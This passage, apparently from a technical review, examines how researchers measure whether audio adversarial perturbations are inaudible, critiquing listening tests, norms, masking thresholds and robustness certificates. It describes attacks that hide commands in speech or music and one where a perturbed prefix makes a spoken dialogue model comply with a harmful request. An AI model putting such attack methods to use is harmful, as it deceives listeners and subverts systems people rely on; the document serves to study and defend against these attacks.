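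In the vocal part, nearly every clip was well below −32 dB on both measures. In the background, the peak measure still looked acceptable, but the ratio of averages was above −32 dB for most clips and above −20 dB for about half of them, which means the perturbation had more than a tenth of the average amplitude of the sound around it. The two measures may disagree because the background part can include the faint start or end of the word, and a few such samples are enough to set the peak but have less effect on an average.

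Eighteen people then each took an ABX test with six trials. Vadillo and Santana sorted the original recordings by level in the file, and each person heard recordings of only one level. The table combines the results of the six listeners in each group.

| Level of the original recording | Correct answers out of 36 | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 97.2% | 85% to 99% |
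| Medium | 33 | 91.7% | 78% to 98% |
| High | 20 | 55.6% | 38% to 72% |

With quiet and medium recordings, people could nearly always tell the altered clip from the original. In a separate task, they rated how natural single clips sounded. Among quiet recordings, 86.9% of the altered clips received one of the two lowest ratings, compared with 14.7% of the clean ones. Listeners could still understand the commands despite the perturbations. They misidentified 13 of 216 clips, and nine of those were clean.

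Vadillo and Santana conclude that the perturbations are not perceivable in loud recordings, but 36 answers are too few to establish this. The upper end of the interval, 72%, is consistent with listeners hearing the difference on 44% of the trials and guessing on the rest. The finding for quieter recordings is much firmer, and one clear failure is enough to show that −32 dB does not guarantee that a perturbation is inaudible.

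Level mattered because the attack limited the L2 norm of every perturbation to 0.1, whatever the recording's level. If the samples ran from −1 to 1, as the reported levels suggest, a perturbation at this limit has an RMS amplitude of about 26 on the 16-bit scale. That is roughly 22 dB below a recording at the boundary between low and medium levels (an average amplitude of 316) and 42 dB below one at the boundary between medium and high (3,162). People who heard only quiet recordings may also have turned up the volume, which would have raised the perturbation further above the threshold in quiet.

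This makes the experiment stronger evidence against the −32 dB cut-off than against the measure itself. A relative measure gives the louder recordings a lower score, and people did find the perturbations harder to hear in those recordings. The preprint doesn't calculate how well either the old or the proposed measure predicts which clips people noticed. The case for the proposed measure is that it agrees with the hearing experiments on masking.

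A page of sound examples, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, lets readers compare the two measures by ear. One clip scores −30 dB on the usual measure and −13 dB on the proposed one, while another scores −32 dB and −7 dB. The second clip is slightly cleaner by the usual measure but clearly noisier by the proposed one. Like the norms, the proposed measure still does not account for frequency.

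The journal version of the study had 36 listeners, twice as many as the preprint. According to the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (2021), the journal version reached the same conclusion, that people can detect some perturbations that count as undetectable by the usual measures. Vadillo told the university that the problem remains open and that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures.

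### Changes of one kind and of several kinds

A measure may be useless as a cut-off and still put clips in the right order. The usual statistic for this is the Spearman rank correlation. One ranks $n$ clips by the measure and again by listeners' ratings, takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each clip, and, if there are no ties, computes

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A norm should give a negative value when people rate similarity, because a larger norm ought to mean a less similar sound.

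A high correlation is easy to get when the clips differ only in the strength of one perturbation. *AS2T* (2022), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, asked online workers whether two clips came from the same speaker and received 77 valid questionnaires. PESQ fell as the L-infinity limit grew, which the paper takes as some evidence that PESQ agrees with people. But any measure that tracks the perturbation's strength would agree equally well, including the L-infinity limit itself. The question was also hard even without an attack, since participants recognised only 45.2% of the unaltered same-speaker pairs as such.

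Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023) provide a better test in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* because they included several kinds of change. They made 90 altered speech clips, adding random noise to 30 at SNRs from 0 to 30 dB and environmental sounds, such as wind, engines, animals or music, to another 30. For the last 30, they changed the speed of the speech or mixed in a copy shifted by 25 semitones, about two octaves. Thirty students rated each altered clip against its original on a scale from 1 to 7.

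| Kind of change | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | SNR | NISQA | Score fitted to these ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.93 | −0.92 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Environmental sounds | −0.28 | −0.48 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Changes of pitch or speed | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| All 90 clips | −0.37 | −0.46 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

For random noise, ranking the clips by either norm gave almost the same order as the listeners' judgements, and a closer match than NISQA or the fitted score. Across all the clips, the correlation between the norms and the listeners' judgements was much weaker.

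A small example shows how mixing kinds of change can have this effect even if a norm works perfectly within each kind. Suppose that three clips with hiss have norms of 1, 2 and 3 and receive ratings of 6, 4 and 2. Three clips with a change of pitch have norms of 4, 5 and 6 and receive ratings of 7, 5 and 3. Within each group the rank correlation is −1. Across all six clips the squared rank differences add up to 42, so

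$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times42}{6\times35}=-0.2$$

The norm fails because it gives the two kinds of change different values even when they are equally noticeable. In the actual data, the norms also did badly within some groups. They barely ranked changes of pitch and speed by how noticeable they were, as the earlier calculations for delays suggested.

Turning one attack up or down on the same recording changes mainly the strength of the perturbation, which a norm can track. Masking-limited and norm-limited attacks put their energy in different parts of the signal, so when researchers compare the two, a lower norm is weak evidence of which one people would find cleaner.

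For random noise, Duan and colleagues report that ratings rose gradually as SNR increased, yet the rank correlation was only 0.40, against −0.93 for the L2 norm. The two correlations would be equally strong if all the recordings had the same energy, so the recordings must have differed a good deal in level or length. The listeners may have kept the volume constant and responded to the absolute loudness of the noise, but Duan and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

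A more serious limitation is that the students rated how similar the *speakers* in the two clips sounded, from 1 (very different) to 7 (very similar). Someone who heard traffic behind an unchanged voice could reasonably answer 7. Environmental sounds did get the best ratings overall, and sometimes got better ratings when they were louder. NISQA may also look worse than it is, because a clean recording that sounds like a different person should get a high score for quality and a low one for speaker similarity. Most of the noise was probably also easy to hear, so the ratings cover degrees of audible change and do not show where audibility begins.

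The fitted score needs particular caution. Duan and colleagues used a procedure from *Perception-Aware Attack* (2022), a study of adversarial music, to train a random forest to predict the ratings from features of the audio. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it can nearly memorise 90 examples. In describing the comparison, they don't mention holding back any clips for testing. If the correlation of 0.92 comes from the training clips, it shows that the model can reproduce those ratings, and the correlation could be much lower on new recordings.

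### Whether a model of hearing does better

Norms ignore masking, so a score built on a model of the ear should match listeners' judgements much better. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this with music in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*. They altered ten-second clips from 1,000 tracks to make 18,000 pairs, each with an original and an altered version. Two hundred volunteers, 50 of whom had a background in music, listened on their own headphones.

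At least five people rated the similarity of each pair on a five-point scale. In a separate forced-choice test with 45,000 trials, listeners heard an original and two altered versions and chose the version that sounded closer to the original. Each version's score was the number of times listeners chose it. The table gives the rank correlation of several measures with these scores.

| Measure | What it uses | Rank correlation |
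|---|---|---|
| SNR | Energy of the waveform difference | 0.26 |
| Log-spectral distance | Differences between spectra in decibels | 0.32 |
| PEMO-Q | A model of the ear | 0.31 |
| CDPAM | A network trained on judgements of difference | 0.22 |
| FAD with VGGish | Embeddings from a network for general audio | 0.33 |
| FAD with MERT | Embeddings from a network for music | 0.44 |
| Model trained by Liu and colleagues | Adapted music embeddings | 0.65 |

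PEMO-Q and a plain comparison of spectra did equally well, only slightly better than SNR. CDPAM, which is based on human judgements, did worse than SNR. Correlations with the similarity ratings were lower still, at 0.18 for SNR and 0.35 for FAD with MERT.

These results show that a measure doesn't become reliable merely because it includes a model of hearing. They are less informative about adversarial perturbations, because of the changes that Liu and colleagues chose:

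- random noise with an L2 norm of 1% to 100% of the signal level, or with an L-infinity norm of 0.1% to 1% of the peak
- noise in one Bark band
- pitch shifts of up to five semitones
- speed changes of up to 20%
- dynamic range compression, which reduces the difference between loud and soft passages

Liu and colleagues say that these changes simulate common attacks, but no program chose any of them to mislead a classifier. Many are also easy to hear. A pitch shift of five semitones, for example, equals the interval between the first two notes of "Here Comes the Bride".

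Changes of pitch and speed put most of the older measures at a disadvantage. When a clip is sped up, its waveform soon drifts out of step with the original. The difference between two unrelated waveforms of equal energy has twice the energy of either, which gives an SNR of −3 dB. A slight change of speed can therefore score about the same as a large one, although only the large one is obvious. PEMO-Q compares the two outputs of its ear model over time, so it probably has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues don't give separate correlations for each kind of change, so PEMO-Q could still be much better than SNR at ordering different kinds of added noise.

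The forced-choice scores show which versions of a clip sounded closest to the original, but not whether anyone could hear a change. Each clip had six versions, apparently one for each kind of change, and each version competed with the other five. The six scores for a clip must therefore add up to 15, whether all the changes were obvious or all were faint. A program could also predict much of the order from the kind of change alone, if listeners usually found a pitch shift worse than faint noise.

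This may have helped the model that Liu and colleagues trained. They adapted the MERT network by training it to produce similar embeddings for an original and its altered version, and they supplied it with the parameters of each alteration. If it also received these parameters during the test, it had information that no other measure had, and that nobody would have about an unfamiliar attack. A simpler adaptation of MERT, which did not use the parameters in this way, reached 0.55. Liu and colleagues trained the model on 80% of their data and tested it on the other 20%, which is an advantage over a score that may have been tested on its own training clips. But the test set contained the same six kinds of change as the training set, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on a new kind.

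None of the three comparisons included a measure of how far a perturbation exceeds a masking threshold, such as the $\varphi$ of Schönherr and colleagues. It remains unknown whether such a measure would match listeners' ranking of adversarial speech better than a norm does.

### When a score becomes the target

All of these correlations describe perturbations that were not optimised against the score. An attack that is optimised against the score can exploit its errors, just as it can exploit errors in a masking threshold, and the score may then no longer match listeners' judgements.

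Suppose a score measures noise only below 4,000 Hz, while people hear noise up to 8,000 Hz. Ordinary hiss covers both ranges, so the score would follow people's ratings closely as the hiss got louder. But a program that minimises the score will move the perturbation above 4,000 Hz, where the score doesn't measure it. The altered clip then gets a perfect score even though it contains an audible whistle. The earlier correlation would not have shown this flaw, because ordinary hiss always has noise in both ranges.

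Neural networks that predict quality have weaknesses that are harder to foresee. Lin and colleagues showed this with DNSMOS P.835, a network that rates noisy speech from 1 to 5 for the quality of the voice, the intrusiveness of the background noise and the overall impression. They searched for perturbations below −30 dB on the peak measure, aiming to raise ratings of 3 or less to 5 and lower all others to 1. In one example, a perturbation at −36 dB, whose peak was about 1/63 of the speech's peak, reduced the three ratings from 4.06, 4.16 and 3.73 to about 1.

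Thirty-five people then heard 30 pairs of clips and said whether the two clips in each pair were identical. One clip was altered in 21 of the pairs, and the clips in the other nine were identical. No pair got more than ten "different" answers, and one of the two pairs that got ten was an identical pair. This is good evidence that most people heard no difference in most of the altered clips, although two of the three collections of recordings contained background noise, which would have helped to mask the changes.

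The statistical test in the paper is less convincing. The listeners gave between 8 and 17 correct answers, and Lin and colleagues compared each total with 15, half of the 30 questions. That is the right baseline only for someone who answers "different" half the time. A listener who hears nothing and says "different" with probability $q$ should on average get

$$21q+9(1-q)=9+12q$$

answers right. Someone who always said "identical" would get nine. Since no pair drew "different" from more than 29% of the listeners, the average total expected from chance was at most about 12. The one person who got 17 right was therefore further above chance than the paper's calculation suggests. With 35 listeners, though, one total that high could still be luck.

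The experiment shows that a predictor's rating can fall sharply when people hear almost no change. An attacker who wants a good score needs a clip that sounds bad to people but gets a high rating. Lin and colleagues also tried this, aiming for ratings of 5 on recordings that the network had rated as noisy. Their perturbations were too small to remove the noise, so where one succeeds, the network gives the top rating to a recording that still sounds noisy.

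A program can exploit a score more easily when it can search more freely. Duan and colleagues used their fitted score, a random forest, to choose among altered clips. Because a random forest has no useful gradient to follow, they tried a limited set of settings, such as pitch shifts in steps of one semitone and speed changes in steps of 0.2.

To make music classifiers more robust, Liu and colleagues searched for the most damaging audio within a fixed distance of the original, as measured by their own model. The classifiers became more accurate under attack, but the listening tests covered only six kinds of change, none of them optimised to mislead a classifier. The correlation of 0.65 therefore doesn't show that audio found by such a search still sounds like the original, even if it is within the distance limit.

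*Perception-Aware Attack* also minimises its fitted score while creating adversarial music, but it also reports how people judged the quality of the result. Those judgements can reveal failures of the score that the score itself cannot, because the program has optimised it.

Retraining can repair some of a predictor's weaknesses. Lin and colleagues perturbed 11,572 training recordings and trained the network to give each altered recording its original rating. On altered versions of 824 new recordings, the average error fell by more than half. But they had made those test perturbations to mislead the old network, and they did not search for new ones that would mislead the retrained network, as an attacker would.

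## What counts as imperceptible and how it can be tested

A score or a listening test supports a claim of imperceptibility only if it measures what the claim is about. Researchers who work on adversarial audio use the word for at least four different standards:

- An altered clip is *indistinguishable* if people who compare it directly with the original hear no difference.
- It is *unremarkable* if people who hear it alone notice nothing odd.
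- Its hidden message is *unintelligible* if people can't make out the words that the machine reports, whatever noise they hear.
- It is *faithful* if people still hear the original words in the original voice, even though the alteration is audible.

A clip that listeners can't tell apart from the original also meets the other three standards, because they will respond to both in the same way. A clip can meet any of those three and still be distinguishable from the original.

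### One clip under four standards

In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma altered four seconds of a Bach cello suite so that DeepSpeech transcribed it as "open the door". The SNR was 5.3 dB, so the perturbation had about 30% of the energy of the music. Fourteen of the 25 people who heard the clip noticed something abnormal. One listener commented, "It was like hearing over a bad Skype connection or phone call". Nobody made out the phrase. Given a list of eight phrases, 16 people couldn't choose, eight chose a wrong one and one chose the right one, which is about what nine people would get by guessing at random.

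The hidden message was therefore unintelligible to these listeners, although with only 25 of them the true rate of recognition could be as high as 11%. The clip probably doesn't count as unremarkable, because 14 listeners called it abnormal, but nobody judged the unaltered music, and some of the 14 might have called that abnormal too. The clip was almost certainly not indistinguishable from the original, since people who noticed distortion without hearing the original would have noticed it more easily if they could compare the two. Faithfulness hardly applies, because the cello music has no words.

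Yakura and Sakuma's definition sets the standard of indistinguishability, requiring that people be unable to notice the difference between the original and the altered clip, but their listeners never heard the original. The same paper reports a similar split for *CommanderSong*, an earlier attack that hid commands in songs. Only 2.2% of listeners realised that the lyrics had changed, but about 65% noticed abnormal noise.

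Spoken commands allow a better test of faithfulness. In *SirenAttack*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) had 200 native English speakers listen to 20 clean and 20 altered one-word commands and pick each word from ten options. The listeners chose the right word for 93.5% of the clean clips and 92.0% of the altered ones, and they never heard an altered clip as the word the attacker wanted. The altered clips were therefore close to faithful in their words, but 38.5% of listeners found them "a little noisy" and another 10.5% found them "noisy". Du and colleagues describe the altered clips as indistinguishable from the originals, but they did not test this by direct comparison or report how many listeners called the clean clips noisy.

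Their results are also evidence against a common rule of thumb, which they attribute to the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, that imperceptible noise needs an SNR of at least 20 dB. Their attack on this recogniser averaged 22.4 dB, and about half of the listeners still reported noise.

### Which standard suits which purpose

Someone who hears an altered song in a shop has no original to compare it with, so the relevant standard is whether the clip sounds unremarkable. Testing this requires including unaltered clips in the same session as a baseline. An attacker may not need to meet even this standard, because a victim who blames a hiss on the headphones is unlikely to suspect an attack. Most of the people who heard noise in Du and colleagues' clips blamed their equipment or something else, and only 7% of all listeners blamed the recording itself.

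An auditor who holds both files, such as an engineer checking whether a protected release still sounds like the master, needs to know whether the two are indistinguishable. (If the auditor only wants to know whether the file has changed, subtracting one version from the other will reveal any difference, however faint.)

A speaker who alters recordings to protect their own voice from cloning does not need to hide the alteration. The recording must be faithful and preferably pleasant to listen to. In the right test, listeners write down the words and judge whether two clips come from the same speaker. The test also needs pairs of unaltered clips for comparison, because people often fail to match even unaltered voices, as the participants in *AS2T* did.

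Unintelligibility matters most when bystanders might hear a command and intervene. In other cases, it is weak evidence that a change is imperceptible, because audible static also contains no intelligible words.

### Converting percentages to sensitivity

Percentages from different kinds of test aren't directly comparable, because some tests are harder than others and some depend on how readily people report noise. Signal detection theory provides a common measure. In the simplest version of the theory, each clip gives the listener an impression of noisiness that varies from one hearing to the next, following a normal distribution. The perturbation raises the average impression, and the sensitivity, $d'$, is this increase divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0 means that the listener can't hear the perturbation.

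If a listener hears a pair of clips and chooses the one that seems cleaner, the expected share of correct answers is

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 66% that Qin and colleagues found for masking-limited clips corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.58. The 75% that experimenters often use to define a threshold corresponds to 0.95.

For single clips, let $H$ be the share of altered clips that people call noisy and $F$ the share of clean clips. Then

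$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

This allows for caution. A listener who hesitates to call anything noisy lowers both $H$ and $F$, and the difference stays about the same.

Qin and colleagues' norm-limited clips give a $d'$ of 1.29 both in pairs and alone, as the theory predicts when listeners answer both questions from the same impression. Their masking-limited clips give 0.58 in pairs but only 0.14 alone. Listeners' reluctance to call a clip "noisy" therefore can't explain why they so often judged these clips clean when they heard them alone. The perturbation seems to have been harder to recognise without the original. The evidence for this is modest, because the gap between 0.14 and 0.58 is only about two standard errors even if every answer was independent.

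An ABX test is harder than a paired choice, because it involves comparing three clips instead of two. On a standard model of the task,

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2}\right)$$

In an ABX test, a $d'$ of 0.58 gives only 54% correct. The 59% that Schwarzer and colleagues found with this test corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.94, higher than the 0.58 for Qin and colleagues' 66%. But Schwarzer and colleagues' result was compatible with guessing, so it doesn't show that their changes were easier to hear than Qin and colleagues', and the lower percentage isn't evidence that they were harder to hear.

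### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Suppose that listeners in a paired test answer correctly on 55 of 100 trials. That isn't significantly different from guessing, but the 95% interval for the true score runs from about 45% to 65%. At 65%, listeners would hear the perturbation on 30% of the trials and guess on the rest. The test is therefore too small to rule out an audible difference, though a paper might report that people couldn't tell the clips apart.

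The number of trials determines how small an effect a test can detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a true score of $P$ significantly different from 50% at the usual 5% level, an experimenter needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{P(1-P)}}{P-0.5}\right)^2$$

independent trials.

| True score in a paired test | Share of trials heard, if people either hear or guess | $d'$ | Independent trials needed |
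|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 0.95 | 29 |
| 66% | 32% | 0.58 | 75 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.36 | 194 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.18 | about 780 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. The choice of test matters as much: detecting a $d'$ of 0.58 would take nearly 1,500 trials in an ABX test instead of 75. With the same number of trials, a researcher could therefore make a finding of no difference more likely by choosing ABX.

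Trials in real experiments are rarely independent, so more of them are needed. If each person completes $m$ trials and the correlation between answers from the same person is $r$, the required number of trials grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)r$. With 30 trials each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.45. The experiment then needs about 1,900 trials instead of 780, and 64 listeners instead of 26. Similarity between answers about the same clip raises these numbers further.

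### Testing for equivalence

To show that a perturbation is inaudible, a researcher has to reverse the usual burden of proof. An equivalence test does this by assuming that people can hear the difference unless the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The test requires a margin, which is the largest effect the researcher is willing to treat as negligible.

If the margin is set at 60% in a test where listeners must identify the altered clip, the researcher can claim success only if the upper limit of the interval for the true score is below 60%. With 150 independent trials, listeners can give at most 79 correct answers. If people truly hear nothing, the perturbation has a little under an 80% chance of passing. A margin of 55% would require about 615 trials to give a similar chance.

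If listeners are asked which clip sounds more natural, the rate at which they choose the original must also stay above a lower limit. Listeners who choose it only 35% of the time can hear the change and prefer the altered clip. Showing that the rate is between 40% and 60% takes about 210 trials.

The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the data, since otherwise almost any result can pass. The right margin depends on how the clip will be used, so statistics can't determine it. At a score of 60%, one person hears the perturbation about a fifth of the time. If ten people are in the room and their chances of hearing it are independent, at least one will hear it 89% of the time. A margin that is reasonable for a clip sent to one person may be much too wide for a broadcast.

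Equivalence tests also work for single clips. In Qin and colleagues' single-clip test, the difference of 4 percentage points between masking-limited and clean clips is based on roughly 170 answers for each kind of clip. The true difference could be as large as 11 points, so the result doesn't establish equivalence within 5 or even 10 points. Showing equivalence within 5 points would take about 760 independent answers for each kind of clip.

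For a claim of imperceptibility, the upper bound on the true score matters more than the lower bound that Schwarzer and colleagues reported. If their interval is roughly symmetrical, the upper bound is about 70%.

### Controls for small impairments

Audio engineers faced the same problem when they wanted to show that a coder did no audible damage. The ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), usually called BS.1116, is the counterpart of MUSHRA for changes that people may barely hear. On each trial, the listener hears the labelled original and two unlabelled clips, the altered version and a hidden copy of the original. Neither the listener nor the experimenter knows which is which. The listener grades both unlabelled clips from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible), and analysts subtract the hidden copy's grade from the altered clip's. An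 average difference near zero means people couldn't reliably find the alteration.

The ITU's method uses experienced listeners and trains them on the kinds of flaw they may hear. For adversarial audio, this would mean playing them loud versions of the perturbation first. Qin and colleagues' listeners improved within 20 questions, so a test of untrained people may overstate how hard a perturbation is to hear. The ITU also specifies the equipment and listening room, which an online test can't control.

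BS.1116 calls for critical material, meaning recordings chosen to expose faults in the system under test. If the recordings are too easy for the system, the experiment will be inconclusive. Studies of adversarial audio usually take clips at random from a standard collection, or choose clips on which the attack succeeded quickly. Critical material for a norm-limited perturbation would include dry speech with long silent pauses. For a perturbation limited by a masking threshold, it would include steady vowels, where the computed threshold tends to allow too much noise.

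Experimenters also screen out people who can't hear differences that others hear reliably. This makes sense when the aim is to find faults, but if nobody hears any difference, there is no basis for screening. Adding a few clips with a faint, known noise would provide one. The result is informative if listeners detect that noise but miss the perturbation. If they miss both, the test wasn't sensitive enough.

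### One limit for all listeners and all clips

A careful listening test shows only what its own listeners could hear with the equipment and recordings used. Claiming that nobody could hear a change would require a limit that holds for the most sensitive listener at any volume. The earlier calculation for a pure tone in silence showed that such a limit allows almost no change.

A limit for a stated range of conditions is more practical. The program can compute the masking threshold at several playback levels and use the lowest value for each time and frequency. In the earlier example of a 70 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, covering volumes within 20 dB of the assumed setting would lower the limit at 1,165 Hz by about 7 dB. In a silent pause, the limit would fall by 20 dB, and by another 20 dB to keep the change inaudible to listeners who are that much more sensitive than average. The limit drops most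 in pauses, where an attacker could add nothing. Rooms are harder to cover because they change the balance between frequencies in ways that the attacker can't predict.

An average score also can't show that the changes are inaudible in every clip. Suppose 98 of 100 clips are inaudibly altered and the other two contain an obvious whistle. In a paired test, people would score 50% on the 98 and 100% on the two, for an average of 51%. The method would therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of 55%.

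Testing 300 clips separately, at 150 independent trials each, would take 45,000 trials. Even if the changes were inaudible in all 300, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, since finding no failures among $n$ random clips gives an upper limit of roughly $3/n$. This limit applies only to clips drawn from the same source. An attacker may listen to the results and release only the cleanest, in which case an average over all the clips would overstate how noticeable the attack is. Someone who protects every recording they publish has to accept the worst results too.

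### What a proof within an L2 ball covers

Proofs of robustness usually cover an L2 ball, which contains every perturbation with an L2 norm below some radius $R$.

The most common method of proof is randomised smoothing. The system adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the recording many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the majority answer. A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. If a large enough share $p$ of them give the same answer, the shift can't overturn the majority as long as

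$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, adapted this to speech recognition. A recogniser has so many possible outputs that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically produced 100 different transcripts, so no transcript had a majority. They therefore asked a yes-or-no question about each transcript: is its WER against a chosen sentence below a limit $k$? If the answer is yes for a share $p$ of the noisy copies, then after any perturbation inside the ball it is still yes for more than half of the noisy copies of the perturbed audio.

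This guarantee is weaker than the word "robust" suggests. The system itself produced the chosen sentence, so the guarantee can hold for a wrong transcript. With $k$ at 20%, a ten-word sentence may also contain one wrong word, such as "off" instead of "on". The guarantee also only concerns what happens in more than half of the noisy runs.

The ball is also very small. Dividing the norm of the speech by $R$ gives the SNR at the edge of the ball:

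$$\text{SNR}_{\text{edge}}=\text{SNR}_{\text{noise}}+10\log_{10}N-20\log_{10}\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$\text{SNR}_{\text{noise}}$ is the ratio of the speech to the added Gaussian noise, and $N$ is the number of samples. At Olivier and Raj's lower noise setting, that ratio was mostly between 10 and 14 dB. For a ten-second clip at 12 dB, with 99% of the noisy copies meeting the limit, the result is $12+52-7\approx57$ dB. The recogniser must transcribe speech with plainly audible noise added, but the proof covers only perturbations with about one five-hundred-thousandth of the energy of the speech. Doubling the length of the clip raises the figure by 3 dB.

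They never computed such a certificate for their recognisers, because it would take tens of thousands of runs per sentence and they could manage only 16, so their evidence comes from attacks. Forcing a chosen sentence on an undefended recogniser took an SNR of 27 dB, while the retrained and smoothed versions took louder noise, at 14 or 8 dB. They conclude that the defence succeeds against all attacks that use inaudible noise, and suggest that noise is hard to perceive at an SNR above 20 to 25 dB. Yet attacks meant only to spoil the transcript raised the WER of one defended recogniser from 9% to 43% at 30 dB. They also left masking-limited attacks out of their results, reasoning that masking doesn't improve the SNR. But a masking-limited attack at 14 dB might be harder to hear than other noise at the same SNR.

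Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) did compute certificates in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, but for the simpler task of sorting one-second spoken commands into 12 classes. With their strongest noise, the classifier was correct with a non-zero radius for 92.1% of the clips. The median radius corresponded to an SNR of 65.9 dB. The formula above gives the same figure when all 10,000 noisy copies agree, so more than half of the clips reached the largest radius the procedure could certify. With more copies or stronger noise, it might have certified larger radii.

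The ball leaves out many inaudible changes and contains some audible ones. For a command with an RMS amplitude of 3,000 on the 16-bit scale, 65.9 dB allows a perturbation with an RMS amplitude of up to 1.5. A barely noticeable 0.4 dB drop in volume changes the samples far more than that, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. But an attacker could put all the permitted energy into a 3,300 Hz beep lasting a fifth of a second. On headphones that play a full-scale signal at 90 dB SPL, the beep would reach the ear at about 13 dB SPL, 18 dB above the threshold in quiet, so people could hear it in a silent pause.

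Park and colleagues show that even the radius is ambiguous unless researchers describe how they prepared the audio. A radius of 0.008 was equivalent to 84 dB for the spoken commands but 91 dB for a collection of environmental sounds, entirely because the environmental clips were five times as long. Smoothing the spectrum instead of the waveform raised certified accuracy on the environmental sounds from 65.5% to 68.4%, but it certified changes to the spectral features, which don't translate directly into changes to the sound. Park and colleagues recommend reporting what the certificate covers, where the noise is added, any processing after that, how the gain is set, the raw radius and its size relative to the signal. This would make certificates easier to compare.

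*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) found that smoothing also worked well against L-infinity attacks, but smoothing's guarantee applies only to the L2 norm.

### Why a masking-based region is harder to certify

A proof for every perturbation below the masking threshold would be much closer to what users want. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, define such a region for a recording $x$ as the set of perturbations for which

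$$|\tilde\delta_{\tau,\omega}|^2\le\eta^2\,\theta_x(\tau,\omega)$$

in every window $\tau$ and frequency bin $\omega$, with the threshold $\theta_x$ in units of power. They report $\eta$ in decibels, so 0 dB allows a perturbation to reach the threshold and −20 dB keeps it at a tenth of that amplitude.

The shape of this region depends on the original recording, which the defender never sees. The system receives $x+\delta$ and can compute the threshold only from that. If it shapes its smoothing noise to match, the noise changes whenever the attacker changes $\delta$, and the proof of randomised smoothing no longer applies because it requires the same noise distribution at every input. Shamsaie and Modarressi recognise the problem and fix the shape of the noise before certifying. They can take the shape from the clean recording, but a deployed system wouldn't have it. Using a single shape for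 all recordings avoids the problem but fits each recording less well.

The number of separate limits makes certification harder. A one-second clip at 16,000 samples a second has about 8,000 independent frequency components. If a perturbation reaches the threshold in all of them, its L2 norm, measured in units of the threshold, is $\sqrt{8000}\approx89$. Smoothing with 10,000 unanimous votes would need noise about 32 dB above the masking threshold to certify robustness to a perturbation of that size. In the worked example of the 1,000 Hz tone, the noise would be more than 20 dB stronger than the tone in the tone's own bin. No recogniser could be expected to transcribe speech through such noise. Gaussian smoothing of the waveform therefore can't certify the whole region, though another method of proof might do better.

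Shamsaie and Modarressi avoid part of this by adding noise inside the model. They defend a dialogue system similar to Moshi, which listens and speaks at the same time and converts incoming speech into 12.5 lists of numbers a second. Their proof covers changes to these lists. They certified 47.0% of the system's decisions at a radius of 0.5. The largest radius they could certify was 0.616, a limit that depends on the strength of the noise and the number of noisy copies.

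They related that radius to sound by estimating how much the conversion magnifies a change in the waveform. The factor was at most 3.7 for 95% of the segments they tested. By this estimate, the certificate covers changes that are about 26 dB or more below the masking threshold. They state that the figure isn't a proof, since some recordings exceed the factor, and that the certificate covers none of their attacks, which ranged from −20 to 0 dB relative to that threshold. Attacks at 0 dB forced the attacker's chosen response 91.7% of the time before retraining and 8.3% after it. That result is for a version of the system that adds no noise in use and therefore has no certificate.

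### How recent studies report imperceptibility

Recent work on spoken dialogue, voice protection and related systems differs widely in the evidence it offers about hearing.

| Study | Target | Evidence about hearing | Standard tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) | Spoken dialogue model | Computed masking threshold | None |
| Hussain and colleagues (2026) | Models that answer questions about videos | Two automatic measures | None |
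| Xu (2026) | Voice cloning | Masking-based limit and automatic scores | None directly |
| *CloneShield* (2025) | Voice cloning | Automatic score and listeners' quality ratings | Close to unremarkable |
| *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) | Detectors of synthetic singing | 20 listeners, with single clips and labelled pairs | Unremarkable and indistinguishable |
| Schwarzer and colleagues (2025) | Speech denoisers | 15 listeners in an ABX test | Indistinguishable |

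The two studies of models that respond to audio assess audibility only by calculation. Shamsaie and Modarressi describe 0 dB as the threshold of audibility and compare defences "at matched perceptibility", meaning that every attack had the same computed limit. They take the masking model, window length and window spacing from earlier attacks on speech recognisers. They also check each frequency bin separately, which has the weakness already described. They measure the sound quality of the dialogue system's replies but report no listening test of the perturbations.

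One of their attacks also shows how a limit can miss the most noticeable part of a change. The attacker plays a three-second prefix before a harmful request to make the system comply. The masking limit applies only to the perturbation added to a clean version of that prefix. At most, it could make the prefix sound like the clean version, so a bystander would still hear three extra seconds of sound, followed by the harmful request spoken aloud.

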